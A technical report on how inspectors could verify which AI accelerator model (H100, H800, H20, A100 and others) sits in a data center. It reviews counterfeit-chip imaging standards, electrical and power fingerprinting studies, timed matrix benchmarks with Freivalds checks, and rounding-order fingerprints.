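The main test used 52 memory chips of one model and 40 of another, with two kinds of camera costing $40 and $390. One camera took the enrollment pictures, and a second camera of the same kind took the later pictures. To simulate swapped labels, Dhanuskodi and colleagues compared chips with the records of other chips 5,000 times. When the two chips came from different molds, the system made no errors with either kind of camera. Zero errors in 5,000 independent trials would suggest a true error rate below about 0.06 percent, but these trials were not independent because they reused the same 92 chips.

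The study also gives a calculated probability of 5.6 × 10⁻³⁶ that packages from two different molds match by chance. An enrolled record has about 3,900 points, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching the wrong chip, so about four accidental matches are normal, and the calculation sets the threshold at 48. This probability deserves much less trust than the measured results, because the calculation assumes that all the points are independent and equally likely to match, and 92 chips are too few to check a number that small.

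Distinguishing chips from the same mold was harder. In the worst combination of chip and camera, a threshold that accepted 90 percent of genuine chips also accepted 10 percent of the fakes. Careful alignment and the use of a single camera improved the results a great deal. With these changes, two pictures of the same chip had at least 603 matching points for the chip model that had previously given the worst results, while pictures of two chips from the same mold had at most 277.

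Dhanuskodi and colleagues also tested how the fingerprints withstand wear by putting chips in a rock tumbler with coarse grit for up to an hour. Most of the worn chips still passed the fingerprint check at a threshold strict enough to reject 95 percent of fakes from the same mold.

There are two obstacles to using this on accelerators. First, the polished silicon on top of an H100 may well be too reflective. In a smaller test with five chips each of ten other package types, a metal can and a wafer-level package failed for that reason, although most plastic packages and a ceramic one looked promising. An inspector could photograph some other part of the module, but the study didn't test that. Second, the study assumes an attacker seeking profit and explicitly excludes states that would spend heavily on a forgery, but a state might be running the data center.

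The other obstacle is that the system recognises individual chips, not their models. If the packaging company enrolled every H100 when packaging it, the record could include the model. No such record exists for the millions of chips already in use. An inspector could still photograph the chips on a first visit, test some of them thoroughly, and use the photographs on a second visit to check that the operator hadn't swapped any.

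### Looking inside without opening

Metal absorbs X-rays much more strongly than silicon or plastic, so an X-ray image of a chip mostly shows its wires, solder and other metal parts. It quickly reveals a package that has no die, or one that has different wiring and a die of the wrong size.

The examiner needs to know what a genuine part looks like. Under SAE International's *AS6171/5* (2022), which covers X-ray methods, the laboratory compares the part with a known genuine example. If it has none, it compares the parts in a uniform batch with one another, using whatever technical data is available. Comparing parts within a batch works for a buyer whose reel of 1,000 chips contains 50 that differ from the rest. It could fail in a data center, because the chips would all match if the operator had replaced every H100 in the rack with the same wrong chip.

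X-rays can also show damage from removing a part from its old circuit board, for instance from heating it too long to melt the solder. This mostly helps catch used parts, but on an accelerator it might show that someone moved the package from one board to another.

Computed tomography combines many X-ray images from different angles into a three-dimensional model. The examiner can then look at one layer at a time, which helps when a package contains several stacked layers of metal. Computed tomography is much slower than ordinary X-ray imaging.

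X-ray fluorescence, a related method, identifies chemical elements, such as the metals in the finish on a chip's leads, from the X-rays they give off. SAE International's *AS6171/3* (2022) is generally meant for parts that haven't been mounted on a circuit board or have been removed from one. Removing an H100 package from its module means melting thousands of solder joints, which is a large risk to take just to test the solder.

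Acoustic microscopes use ultrasound, typically above 10 megahertz according to SAE International's *AS6171/6* (2016). The sound passes through solid material but reflects strongly where it meets air, so even a thin crack or gap between layers stands out. Water has to carry the sound from the scanner to the part. The method doesn't destroy the chip, and the defects it finds can indicate earlier use, bad storage or rough handling. They are little help in identifying the model, because a well-kept H800 would look as free of defects as a well-kept H100.

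A thermal camera can show where a coating is thicker or poorly attached, because those areas warm and cool differently. Near-infrared light passes through silicon, so a near-infrared microscope can show a die's circuits from behind if its back is bare. Terahertz waves, which lie between infrared and microwaves, pass through plastic and partly reflect from each layer, so they can measure a coating on a plastic package, but they can't pass through metal.

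Researchers have tried to automate the search for defects with texture analysis, in which software divides an image into blocks, measures how brightness varies within each one, and flags blocks that differ from the rest. These measurements can replace an examiner's impression that a surface looks odd. But there are few large collections of images of counterfeit chips to test the software on, and success on a handful of plastic-packaged chips doesn't establish its error rate on accelerators. The software would also need to work on reflective silicon, where uneven lighting or leftover thermal paste could look like a defect.

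Thummala and colleagues wrote in 2026 that laboratories still use the most thorough methods on small samples or on parts that already look suspicious, which doesn't suggest that automation has made detailed imaging fast enough for every chip. They add that interpretation becomes subjective and prone to error without a trusted reference image. They are summarizing current practice, not reporting measurements. Their own experiment was an electrical test in which software looked for anomalies in a microcontroller's power use.

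### Opening the package

If inspecting the outside leaves doubt, the laboratory can remove the package's lid or dissolve its plastic to look at the die. SAE International's *AS6171/4* (2016) covers this method and describes it as destructive. For plastic packages, laboratories usually dissolve the plastic with hot acid, then examine the die under a microscope.

Designers often put text in the metal layers of a die, such as the company's name, a design number, a revision code or a year. Someone who buys finished chips can't change this text without damaging the circuit. The layout is even better evidence, because an experienced examiner can compare the blocks of memory and logic with those on a reference die. This comparison very reliably catches parts with the wrong silicon. Dhanuskodi and colleagues mention supposed microcontrollers that were really relabeled voltage regulators, which have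 very different circuits.

Engineers mount the H100's GH100 die upside down, with its circuits facing the board. Removing the cooler exposes the back of the die without any acid, but the text in the metal layers is on the other side. To read it, the laboratory would have to take the die off, which destroys the module, or look through the silicon with infrared light. Infrared microscopes resolve details of roughly a micrometer, which is enough to distinguish a GH100 from the A100's GA100 by layout, though small text may be harder to read. Infrared imaging should be possible without harming the chip, at least if the back of the die is clean and smooth. An inspectorate would want to try it on reference samples first.

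The back of a die can also carry a laser-engraved code, which can record more than the design. On gaming cards, NVIDIA engraves codes that include the product variant. The RTX 4090 has a die marked AD102-300, while the RTX 4090 D, a slower version NVIDIA made for China, uses the same AD102 design but has a die marked AD102-250. Such a code can identify a model that the circuits alone can't because the manufacturer engraves it after sorting the die, but someone else could grind it off and engrave another. The text in the metal layers is harder to forge, but it identifies only the design.

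### Standards and defect coverage

There are several standards for this work, aimed at different users. IDEA-STD-1010, from a trade association of independent distributors, covers inspecting components traded on the open market, according to University of Florida's *Counterfeit Detection and Avoidance* (2018). Companies that buy parts and build them into equipment can use SAE International's *AS5553E Counterfeit Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical (EEE) Parts* (2025), the latest revision of a 2009 standard. It covers how to avoid, detect and dispose of counterfeits, with more precautions where a failure would matter more.

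The AS6171 standard is for testing laboratories. According to SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016), it applies once a buyer has decided to use parts that have no reliable record of custody back to the manufacturer, or that seem risky for another reason. The general document sets requirements for choosing tests according to risk, and numbered sheets such as those above describe the individual methods. AS6171 also includes sampling rules. A checklist from PJLA, a laboratory accreditation body, requires an acceptance level of zero for lots of up to 200 devices, so a single failure in the sample fails the lot.

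According to SAE, "No amount of testing can confirm an item as authentic." Only an unbroken chain of custody could do that. Tests can still help an inspector who only needs to know the model, because they can establish some relevant facts, such as the design of the die, even if the chip's history remains unknown.

Laboratories need to know roughly what each test catches to choose among them. Guin, Huang and colleagues (2014) noted in their survey of the field, *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits*, that a few testing standards existed but there was not enough research. Guin, Mohammad Tehranipoor and others developed a score called counterfeit defect coverage. SAE International's standard now includes it as *AS6171/1 Suspect/Counterfeit Test Evaluation Method*.

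The score starts from a list of known defects, such as sanding marks or a missing die. For each pair of a test and a defect, specialists estimate how confident they are that the test would find the defect, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a laboratory runs several tests, their combined confidence for one defect is

x = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃)…

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the values for each test. For example, if a microscope has a value of 0.7 for a resurfaced package and a solvent test has 0.8, together they have 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.94. The coverage is then the average of these combined values over all defects, with common defects counting for more:

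coverage = (f₁X₁ + f₂X₂ + …) / (f₁ + f₂ + …)

Here f is how often a defect occurs and X is the combined confidence for it.

This score could mislead an inspector. Suppose 60 percent of defects are resurfaced packages, 30 percent are wrong dies and 10 percent are right dies with the wrong fuse settings. If the tests have values of 0.94, 0.9 and 0 for these defects, the coverage is 0.564 + 0.27 + 0 = 83 percent. Despite this high score, the tests would never catch an operator who declared H800s as H100s.

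SAE's method partly addresses this problem by having the laboratory also report which defects its tests miss entirely and which they cover too weakly. An inspector should read that list before the percentage. The method also includes a procedure for choosing the test sequence with the best coverage for a given cost and time, except at the highest risk level.

Coverage is calculated from specialists' estimates and is easy to confuse with detection probability, the chance that a test flags a real substitution. A coverage score of 90 percent doesn't mean that a laboratory examined 100 known counterfeits and caught 90. The formula also assumes that tests fail independently, but a coating good enough to pass under the microscope may also be more likely to pass the solvent test. The score doesn't account for false alarms, so a test that rejected every genuine chip could still get the maximum score.

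The weights also suit accelerators poorly. Most known counterfeits are recycled or remarked parts, and in 2011 analog chips made up 25 percent of reported counterfeits and microprocessors 13 percent, according to the University of Florida. Tests that score well against that mix are good at finding old, cheap parts that have been cleaned up. An inspector looking for export variants would need a different list of defects with different weights.

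SAE's evaluation method also does not address how well tests detect tampering. *AS6171 Overview for ANSI Meeting* (Azarian, 2022) confirms that the standard did not yet cover tampered parts, though future releases would. These scores therefore don't measure how well a test detects altered firmware on a genuine card, which is one of the substitutions an inspector most needs to catch.

### An H100 on the examination table

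An accelerator's model name and serial number are usually on labels on the card, module or circuit board. These labels are easy to read and replace, as the SANDKYAN stickers showed. The code on the back of the die is more useful, but the cooler covers it.

To inspect the chip on an air-cooled card, an examiner has to remove the card, unscrew the heat sink and clean off the thermal paste. In a liquid-cooled server, the chip is covered by a cold plate, a metal block with coolant flowing through it, and someone may have to disconnect or drain the cooling loop first. Afterwards, someone has to apply new paste and press the parts together evenly, because too much force on one corner can crack bare silicon. A skilled technician might need an hour for one card, and the operator could reasonably want its own technician to do the work.

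X-raying a chip through its cooler often wouldn't work well, because a thick copper plate absorbs much of the beam and the fins and channels add their own pattern to the image. The cooler probably has to come off for the X-ray as well as for the microscope, so an inspector who wants both should do them in one session.

Once the die is exposed, its size is easy to measure. A B200 would be easy to tell from an H100 because it has two large dies. An A100 would be harder to distinguish, because its GA100 die measures 826 square millimeters and the H100's GH100 measures 814. If both dies were square, their sides would differ by about 0.2 millimeters. A measuring microscope or a side-by-side comparison with reference samples can reveal that difference, but a ruler can't. The die's proportions and the arrangement of parts around it may be easier clues.

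Size doesn't separate the Hopper models from each other, because as far as is known they all share a die design.

Inspectors can check the memory stacks next, but counting them by eye can overstate how many the chip uses. The H100 SXM uses five stacks, but photographs show a block in each of the package's six positions. The sixth block could be a plain piece of silicon that supports the package mechanically, or a real stack that NVIDIA has disabled, for instance because it failed a test.

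An X-ray could distinguish a plain spacer from a real memory stack. A memory stack consists of several thin dies with thousands of vertical metal connections through them and tiny solder bumps between the layers. A plain spacer has no such connections, so it should look almost empty. Wiring and solder below the stacks may clutter a single image taken from above, in which case the laboratory would need to tilt the chip or use tomography.

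If an X-ray shows a spacer in the sixth position, the chip has at most five working memory stacks. That is strong evidence against an H200, whose 141 GB probably come from six stacks of 24 GB with a little held back. It is also evidence against an H20, since 96 GB is six times 16. If the X-ray shows six real stacks, the chip could be any of these models, including an H100 with one stack disabled, because an X-ray can't show whether a stack works.

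The number of layers may not help either. Memory makers have sold both 16 GB and 24 GB stacks with eight layers, using denser dies for the larger one. An H20 and an H200 could therefore have the same number of stacks and layers.

If a card works, an easier way to check its memory is to fill it with data and read the data back. A card with 80 GB can't store 141 GB of random numbers. An X-ray is more useful when the operator has a reason to make the chip seem less capable than it is, because firmware can hide memory from a program but can't hide a memory stack from an X-ray. Even then, the image only shows that the memory might be there.

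The H800 PCIe is the hardest of these cases because it has the same die, compute units and memory as the H100 PCIe. If the circuit boards also match, the only physical differences are the labels, perhaps the code on the back of the die, and whatever fuses or firmware limit the H800's double-precision arithmetic. Safa, Mosavirik and Tajik (2023) write in *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis* that the main shortcoming of inspecting packages and dies is that it cannot verify how a chip works electrically.

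In principle, a laboratory could strip the die layer by layer and look for the fuses with an electron microscope. It would have to find a few tiny structures among 80 billion transistors, and some types of fuse leave hardly any visible change. It would then need NVIDIA's records to know what each fuse does. If the restriction were in the firmware, which is stored outside the die, the laboratory would find nothing. The process would also destroy the chip, and the result would apply only to that chip. Timing a double-precision calculation, by contrast, takes seconds and leaves the chip intact.

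## Electrical, electromagnetic and power tests

Imaging can't distinguish an H800 PCIe from an H100 PCIe because both have the same die. A laboratory could instead measure how long signals take to cross the chip, how much current leaks through it when it is idle, how its power lines respond to a test signal, or the electromagnetic radiation it emits while running.

Two chips with the same label may give different readings because they have different designs, as when someone has put an H100 label on an A100. Chips of the same design also vary, because transistors never come out exactly alike and a factory's average output drifts over time. Manufacturers use some of this variation to sort chips into grades, which is called binning. Use also slowly damages transistors, which then respond more slowly and need a higher voltage to switch on. A single reading can't separate these causes, because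 a slow chip might be a lower grade, an old chip, or a new one from a slightly slow batch.

Traditionally, testers put a loose chip in a socket, measure voltages, currents and delays at its pins, and compare them with the data sheet or with genuine parts. Guin and colleagues' 2014 survey covers these parametric tests, along with path-delay tests, which time a signal along a route through the circuit. Neither kind suits an H100, because it is soldered to its board. Most newer methods need less access to the pins.

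### Identifying memory chips

Static memory, or SRAM, is the fast memory in a processor's caches. Each cell contains two small circuits that hold each other in one of two states. When the power comes on, the cell settles on 0 or 1 before any program has written to it. Small differences between the transistors determine which value it takes, so the pattern across a chip depends on the chip's layout and factory as well as on chance.

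Talukder and colleagues recorded these patterns on 345 SRAM chips, 15 for each of 23 part numbers from five manufacturers. They read each chip 20 times and reduced the data to seven statistics, such as the share of cells that start as 1. Software trained on ten chips of each part number then tried to identify the other five. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed chips and false matches, was 93 percent for the manufacturer but only 71 percent for the part number. None of the chips was a known counterfeit, so the study treated chips of any other make or part number as counterfeits.

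Some of the errors are harmless, because several pairs of part numbers seem to differ only in how the manufacturer packs them for shipping. But two other pairs differ only in temperature grade, and telling those apart is much more like telling an H800 from an H100. In one of these pairs, the software correctly identified one of the five commercial-grade chips and two of the five industrial-grade ones. The method detects a different manufacturer's design well but is poor at distinguishing grades of the same design.

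Dynamic memory (DRAM) is used in a computer's main memory and in an accelerator's memory stacks. In *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory*, Talukder, Menon and colleagues (2019) identified DRAM by the pattern of errors it makes when run too fast. They caused the errors by giving the memory 5 nanoseconds to open a row of cells instead of the recommended 10 to 15. They divided 25 memory modules from three manufacturers into seven classes. For each class, they trained software on one module and tested it on the other 24, one page of memory at a time.

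In the best class, at least 95 percent of pages matched in every genuine module, and at most 0.2 percent matched in any module from another class. The narrowest gap, between about 70 percent and 26 percent, is still wide enough to set a threshold. This evidence comes from only four classes. Two others had only one module each, so there was no second genuine module to test.

The two modules in the remaining class didn't match each other at all. The researchers compared the circuit boards by eye, found that one board's layout didn't match its label, and concluded that the module was either fake or mislabeled. The electrical test had found a real discrepancy, but it couldn't show which module was wrong. An inspector with a single reference H100 of doubtful origin would have the same difficulty.

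### Estimating a chip's age

SRAM can also show that a chip has been used. A cell that holds a 0 for years becomes more likely to start up as a 1, because the transistor that was switched on has worn more than the other transistor in the pair. Software tends to store more zeros than ones, so used chips should start up with more ones than new chips.

In *Silicon Dating*, Williams, Lind and colleagues (2020) measured 18 new microcontrollers of one type and aged five chips with heat and excess voltage while the chips ran typical programs. They calculated that 156 hours of this treatment equaled about five years of normal use, then applied the measured changes to many simulated chips. The method correctly classified 84.1 percent of the five-year-old chips without knowledge of their software and 92.0 percent with it. For chips with five months of use, the figures were 72.9 and 82.8 percent. These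 accuracies depend on a statistical model and five physically aged chips, none of which came from discarded equipment.

The data in the memory also matter. In a separate trial, Talukder and colleagues aged 22 SRAM chips for an hour while writing random numbers to them. The share of ones moved unpredictably, although the number of cells that started inconsistently tended to fall. An AI accelerator's caches hold constantly changing data, so they might show less of the bias that Williams and colleagues relied on.

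Age estimates could expose an operator who displays only worn-out cards, but they don't help to identify the model.

### Sending signals into the power lines

A board's power delivery network includes the voltage regulators, the wiring, the capacitors that smooth the supply, and the power lines inside the chips. Its impedance, or opposition to alternating current, varies with frequency in a way that depends on all of these parts. A tester can send in a weak signal at many frequencies and measure what comes back, without removing the chip from the board.

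Safa and colleagues used this method on 22 genuine microcontrollers from two families, at frequencies from 1 megahertz to 1 gigahertz. They averaged the measurements from the genuine chips and drew a band six standard deviations wide around the average. As stand-ins for counterfeits, they aged two genuine chips, one from each family, for 216 hours at 5.5 volts instead of 3.3, and broke a third chip with too much voltage. The measurements from all three fell outside the band at some frequencies.

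The result is encouraging, but the test included no chip of another model and no separate set of genuine chips to check for false alarms. False alarms seem likely without a stricter rule, because the researchers measured 5,000 frequencies. If genuine chips vary along a bell curve, each would fall outside the band at about 13 of those frequencies by chance. The method also requires the tester to halt the chip in a known state, because its impedance changes as it works and depends on the firmware loaded.

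*PDNPulse* (Zhu, Shan and colleagues, 2022) tested whole boards with the power off. The researchers used probes to measure impedance at and between several points, then calculated how far the resulting curves were from those of genuine boards. They tried seven board designs, and their test of Intel network adapters is the most realistic because it used real counterfeits. The method separated three fakes from three genuine adapters, even when the researchers probed a power pin on the motherboard instead of the adapter.

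They also bought five boards of each of two similar designs that carry a programmable chip called an FPGA, and replaced the FPGA on two boards of each design with a recycled one. On the first design, the method detected both recycled chips without a false alarm. Removing and resoldering a chip made little difference, so the soldering didn't explain the result. On the second design, no single threshold separated the recycled chips from the genuine ones, because a genuine FPGA from week 21 of 2020 differed more from the other two, both from week 33, than one of the recycled chips did.

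### Listening to a chip and watching its power

Currents inside a working chip produce electromagnetic signals that a probe held close to the package can pick up. *EMFORCED* (Stern, Botero and colleagues, 2020) uses machine learning on these signals to look for remarked and cloned chips. The method feeds the chip a clock signal, the regular pulse that keeps its circuits in step, and records what the clock wiring emits. The chip doesn't have to run a program. An early demonstration used 30 microcontrollers from three vendors, all versions of the old 8051 design, and the approach's reported accuracy is 99 percent. But different vendors' versions can have very different layouts, so this result is weak evidence that the method can distinguish two grades of the same die.

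*To See or Not to See* (2025), a survey of device fingerprinting, notes that electromagnetic methods usually have a short range. It also finds that current fingerprinting systems often don't account for other devices nearby or for opponents who try to defeat them. An inspector in a data center would have to deal with both.

Power consumption is easier to measure consistently because the result doesn't depend on where someone holds the probe. In January 2026, Thummala and colleagues proposed screening large numbers of chips this way. They recorded a microcontroller's power use while it encrypted data, and trained software on 1,600 recordings of normal operation. At a threshold that flagged 1 percent of normal recordings, the software flagged 93.2 percent of recordings made with altered firmware.

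The paper describes this as catching 93.2 percent of tampered devices, but the figure is a detection rate for recordings, all from one microcontroller in one session. It doesn't show how the software would perform on a second chip. The experiment also didn't test a counterfeit chip, only changed firmware on a genuine one.

The software flagged nearly every recording with an added delay, 52.6 percent of those with a small change to the encrypted output, and none of those with a hidden backdoor command. Thummala and colleagues explain that the chip never ran the backdoor during the test, so the recordings looked normal. This doesn't fit their numbers, because about 10 of the 1,000 backdoor recordings should still have set off false alarms, and none did. They also report a score for how well the software separated backdoor recordings from normal ones, where 0.5 means pure chance. The score was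 0, which would mean that every backdoor recording looked more normal than every normal one. Either the published figures contain a mistake or something else changed between recordings, such as the temperature. If something else changed, the other detection rates might also be too high.

### Reference samples and unfamiliar batches

All these methods need reference samples, and one sample is rarely enough. Zhu and colleagues' FPGA boards show the problem that can arise when a genuine chip comes from a batch that the references don't cover. Their remedy is to measure several genuine batches and find which one the new board most resembles. In a test on 39 Arduino boards (small hobby computers) from three vendors, the method reliably identified every board using three measuring points and four reference boards from each batch or vendor. It worked well only after the researchers noticed that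 one vendor's boards came from two batches that looked identical.

Software can sometimes recognize products from unfamiliar batches. In the DRAM study, three of the classes included modules made in different countries, and software trained on a single module still gave the other modules in that class much higher scores than modules from other classes. How much batches vary seems to depend on the product, so an inspectorate would have to measure it for H100s.

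Small differences between genuine boards can also cause false alarms. Zhu and colleagues bought seven new computer motherboards of one model from two production lines, treated one line as genuine and the other as counterfeit, and separated the two groups perfectly. The test was impressively sensitive, since the difference came from a single transistor. But all seven boards were genuine, so an inspector with references from only one line would have rejected every board from the other.

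Temperature had a smaller effect in these studies, though they tested only modest changes. Heating the SRAM chips from 25 to 45°C left the manufacturer score at 93 percent and lowered the part-number score from 71 to 68. For one manufacturer with several very similar parts, the score fell from 53 to 43. Heating the DRAM chips by 15 degrees barely changed the results. A GPU under load can easily warm up by more than that, and its leakage current rises with temperature.

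An inspector also has to decide which chips to use as references. Software trained only on genuine H100s can flag anything unusual, including a harmless new board revision. If the main worry is H800s, training on both models is better, preferably with several batches of each. NVIDIA could supply these chips far more easily than an inspectorate could buy them.

### On a 700-watt accelerator

The experiments above tested microcontrollers, memory chips, FPGAs and ordinary circuit boards, not GPUs, so their accuracy figures don't apply to an H100.

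The memory tests would be hard to apply to GPUs. A GPU's start-up routine probably clears its caches before an inspector's program can read them, and running its memory too fast would mean overriding the memory controller, which probably requires NVIDIA's help. Even if the tests worked, they might not tell models apart. The DRAM test would identify the memory stacks, which can be the same on different models, and the caches of an H100 and an H800 belong to the same die design.

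The very low impedance of an AI accelerator's power supply is a problem for impedance tests. If 500 of an H100 SXM's 700 watts go to the compute circuits at about 1 volt, the current is 500 amperes, and keeping the voltage steady to within 0.05 volts requires an impedance of around 0.0001 ohms. One of Zhu and colleagues' test boards had 0.2 ohms at low frequencies, about 2,000 times as much. Accelerator boards reach such low impedance with many capacitors, and in their simulations, adding capacitors made changes harder to detect. With the power off, the voltage regulators also disconnect the chip's supply from the rest of the board, so a probe at the card's power connector would mostly measure the board. That might still expose an A100 card in an H100 housing, but it would be unlikely to expose an H800 that uses the same board as an H100.

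Measuring a GPU's electromagnetic emissions would require a probe close to the package, which sits under a thick metal cooler, often in a server with seven other GPUs. Removing the cooler would help, but the chip could then run at full power for a moment at most.

Measuring power looks more practical. A technician can put a meter on the supply to a card or server without removing the cooling. The meter should be the inspector's own, because the card's firmware controls the readings from its built-in sensor. Two genuine H100s will probably not draw exactly the same power, because leakage current, fans, coolant temperature and power settings vary. An inspectorate would therefore need to measure many cards before setting a threshold, and these experiments don't show whether power measurements can tell an H100 from an H800.

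Using the same meter to check a timed benchmark takes less precision than using it to identify the chip by power use alone. If a card appears to complete an H100's work while drawing only 50 watts, another machine is almost certainly doing the calculation.

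## Timed benchmarks and numerical fingerprints

A timed benchmark gives a chip a fixed amount of work and measures how long it takes. The test doesn't damage the chip, and researchers have run versions of it on data-center GPUs, including H100s. Chips of different generations also round numbers slightly differently, so both the running time and the numerical results can help identify a chip.

### Why a fast result proves more than a slow one

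Performance tests are much better at catching a chip passed off as a faster model than one passed off as a slower model, because a chip can't exceed its hardware limit but can easily run below it. A chip that can perform at most R operations per second needs at least W/R seconds to perform W operations, whatever software it runs. An operator with administrator rights can lengthen that time by lowering the card's clock speed or power limit.

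Suppose an operator has declared an H20 as an H100. The inspector asks the card to multiply two square matrices with 16,384 rows each. Every entry in the answer takes 16,384 multiplications and about as many additions, so the whole product takes

2 × 16,384³ ≈ 8.8 trillion operations.

An H100 SXM needs at least 8.9 milliseconds (ms) to finish the benchmark at its published peak of 989 trillion operations per second, while an H20 needs at least 59 ms at its reported 148 trillion. A 30 ms deadline would catch an H20 declared as an H100, with ample margin for error. But an operator who declares an H100 as an H20 only has to delay the card's answer by another 50 ms to pass the test.

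The table gives the shortest possible times for this test and two others, calculated from the published and reported speeds in the earlier specification table. The last column is for a smaller product in double precision.

| Model | 16-bit product, 16,384 rows (ms) | Reading 60 GB from memory (ms) | Double-precision product, 8,192 rows (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 or A800 80GB SXM | 28 | 29 | 56 |
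| H100 SXM | 9 | 18 | 16 |
| H100 PCIe | 12 | 30 | 22 |
| H800 PCIe | 12 | 30 | 1,400 |
| H20 | 59 | 15 | 1,100 |
| H200 SXM | 9 | 13 | 16 |

An inspector who timed only the memory would rank the H20 above the H100 SXM and let it pass. Timing only the 16-bit product would catch the H20 but miss the H800 PCIe, which matches the H100 PCIe in the first two columns. Timing the double-precision product would also catch the H800, which takes more than a second instead of about 22 ms.

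None of the three tests can tell an A800 from an A100. Telling them apart requires timing a transfer between two cards over NVLink, which should take 1.5 times as long on A800s. A badly seated connector could also slow the link, so after a slow result the test should be repeated with other parts before anyone accuses the operator.

### Clocks, heat and realistic speeds

The published peak is the number of compute units, times the operations each unit performs per clock cycle, times an assumed clock speed, so a chip running at a higher clock speed could exceed it. The H100 SXM has 132 units that each perform 4,096 operations per cycle on 16-bit matrices, which comes to 989 trillion per second at about 1.83 gigahertz. Many H100s can run at nearly 2 gigahertz for a while, which would cut the minimum time from 8.9 to about 8.2 ms. Such differences matter little in the H20 example, because the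 H20 would have to double its speed to meet the 30 ms deadline.

The calculation also assumes that the H20's limit is in its silicon or fuses. If the limit were in firmware, an owner could remove it and pass the test, but the chip would then actually be that fast. Limiters can slow one kind of calculation without slowing others, as NVIDIA's restriction on cryptocurrency mining did, so the benchmark should resemble the work the inspector cares about.

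Real programs fall short of peak speed. A well-tuned matrix multiplication on an H100 SXM typically reaches roughly 60 to 80 percent of it, so the example would take about 11 to 15 ms. The H100 PCIe has a theoretical minimum of just under 12 ms, so based on peak figures alone, a result of 13 ms could come from either card. But the PCIe card also falls short of its peak, partly because its power limit is half as high, so comparing the result with reference samples of both cards would probably tell the two apart.

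Heat makes results harder to compare. A single multiplication finishes before the chip warms up, but during a minute of continuous work the card may reach its power or temperature limit and lower its clock. A genuine H100 in a badly cooled rack could then miss a strict deadline. The numbers in the matrices also affect the results, because random numbers make more transistors switch than zeros do and so draw more power.

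An inspector should fill the matrices with random numbers, warm up the card, repeat the test a few hundred times and look at the fastest runs. Heat and interference only slow the runs down, so the fastest ones come closest to the hardware's limit.

Timing can be very repeatable if the workload is designed for it. In *SAGE*, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) wrote a checksum program for the A100 that used 99 percent of the chip's peak arithmetic performance. The program averaged 494.1 ms over 100 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.9 ms. Adding a single do-nothing instruction to its 428-instruction loop raised the average to 497.7 ms, above their alarm threshold of 496.4 ms. They expected that threshold to cause a false alarm in about one run out of 200.

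This precision doesn't carry over directly to an inspection. SAGE is meant to prove that a GPU is running unaltered code, and it assumes that the verifier already knows the GPU's model and clock speed. The result also shows how much one set-up varies from run to run, while an inspector needs to know how much genuine A100s vary from each other. The 99 percent figure comes from a version without self-modifying code, one of the design's protections against tampering. With it on, the program reached only 75 percent.

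### Checking the answer cheaply

A card could meet the deadline by returning an incorrect result, so the inspector needs to check the matrix product, preferably without owning a second H100. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) uses a method for this that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977.

Suppose the card returns a matrix C as the product A × B. The inspector picks a random list r of zeros and ones, one for each row, then calculates A × (B × r) and C × r. If C is right, the two results agree apart from rounding. If C is wrong, they disagree with probability at least one half. Each round takes about 1.6 billion operations, which an ordinary processor can do quickly, compared with 8.8 trillion to recompute A × B in full. Monfared and colleagues used five rounds, so a wrong answer would pass with probability at most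 1 in 32. Twenty rounds would lower that to one in a million.

The tolerance for rounding errors has to be tight. Otherwise, a card could save time by calculating with less precise numbers without the inspector noticing the larger errors.

The answer, C, is also large. At 16 bits per number, it takes up about half a gigabyte, and copying it from the card to the server could take about as long as the multiplication. The card can instead send a short digest of C before the deadline and the full matrix afterwards. The inspector checks that the two match, and picks r only after receiving the digest, when it is too late for the operator to adjust C.

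### Four probes on a T4 and an H100

In February 2026, Monfared and colleagues described four probes that are meant to detect whether a GPU is secretly doing other work, rather than identify its model. The probes don't require trusting the chip's firmware. The researchers tested two of them on a T4, a small data-center GPU from 2018, and the other two on an H100.

In the hashing probe, the GPU tries inputs to a hash function until one produces a small enough output. How long this takes depends on luck. Solving times on the T4 followed an exponential distribution, in which the standard deviation equals the average, so a single time is weak evidence about the chip. An inspector would need about 400 solutions to measure the average to within about 5 percent.

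In the sequential probe, each step depends on the previous step's result, so a GPU can't finish one chain faster by using more cores. The T4 ran 256 chains in parallel. Its times were much more consistent than in the hashing probe and grew almost in proportion to the number of steps.

Like the hashing probe, the matrix probe is a puzzle that depends partly on luck. It uses multiplications of matrices with 32,768 rows, which exercise the H100's tensor cores. Timing a fixed multiplication would be a better way for an inspector to identify the chip's model.

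All three probes slowed down when a language model was running on the same GPU. The experiment was meant to show this slowdown, but the same effect could make a genuine H100 fail a timed test of which model it is. The inspector should check that nothing else is running on the card before starting the timer.

The last probe tests memory residency, or whether data are in the GPU's own memory. The inspector stores a large block of random data there. At an unpredictable moment, the inspector sends a fresh random number, which the GPU must combine with the stored data in a long calculation that jumps around in memory. If the operator has moved the data to the server's main memory, every access goes over a much slower connection. Monfared and colleagues ran this test 550 times on an H100 with 60 GB of data. Moving the data off the card added more than 350 ms, and the two sets of times were easy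 to tell apart. When they ran a 72-billion-parameter language model alongside the test, the model and the test data didn't both fit, and the delay made this detectable.

The researchers didn't test a weaker chip in place of the H100, and they state that they didn't quantify false positives or false negatives. The experiment therefore shows that the probe detects data in the wrong memory, but not how reliably it would tell one chip model from another.

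A memory test could distinguish an H200 from an H100, which no test of matrix speed can do. The inspector could load 120 GB of random data. An H200 can hold all of it and read it in as little as 25 ms. An H100 can hold at most 80 GB and would have to fetch the other 40 GB from the server, which takes about two thirds of a second at 60 GB per second, close to the slot's limit. The data must come from the inspector and be truly random, because a card could regenerate data made by a known formula instead of storing it. As with speed, the test works in one direction only, since an H200 can easily be made to look as if it has less memory.

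### Rounding errors as a model fingerprint

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of additions can change the result. Take the 16-bit numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1. Adding the first two gives 0, and adding 1 gives 1. But if the computer starts with −65,504 + 1, it can't represent −65,503 and rounds it back to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

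A tensor core adds many products at once, and NVIDIA doesn't document exactly how. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked it out in *Hawkeye* by feeding carefully chosen numbers to the hardware. For 16-bit numbers, chips of the A100's generation add the first eight products to the running total and then add the next eight. Chips of the H100's generation add all sixteen at once and keep one more bit during the addition.

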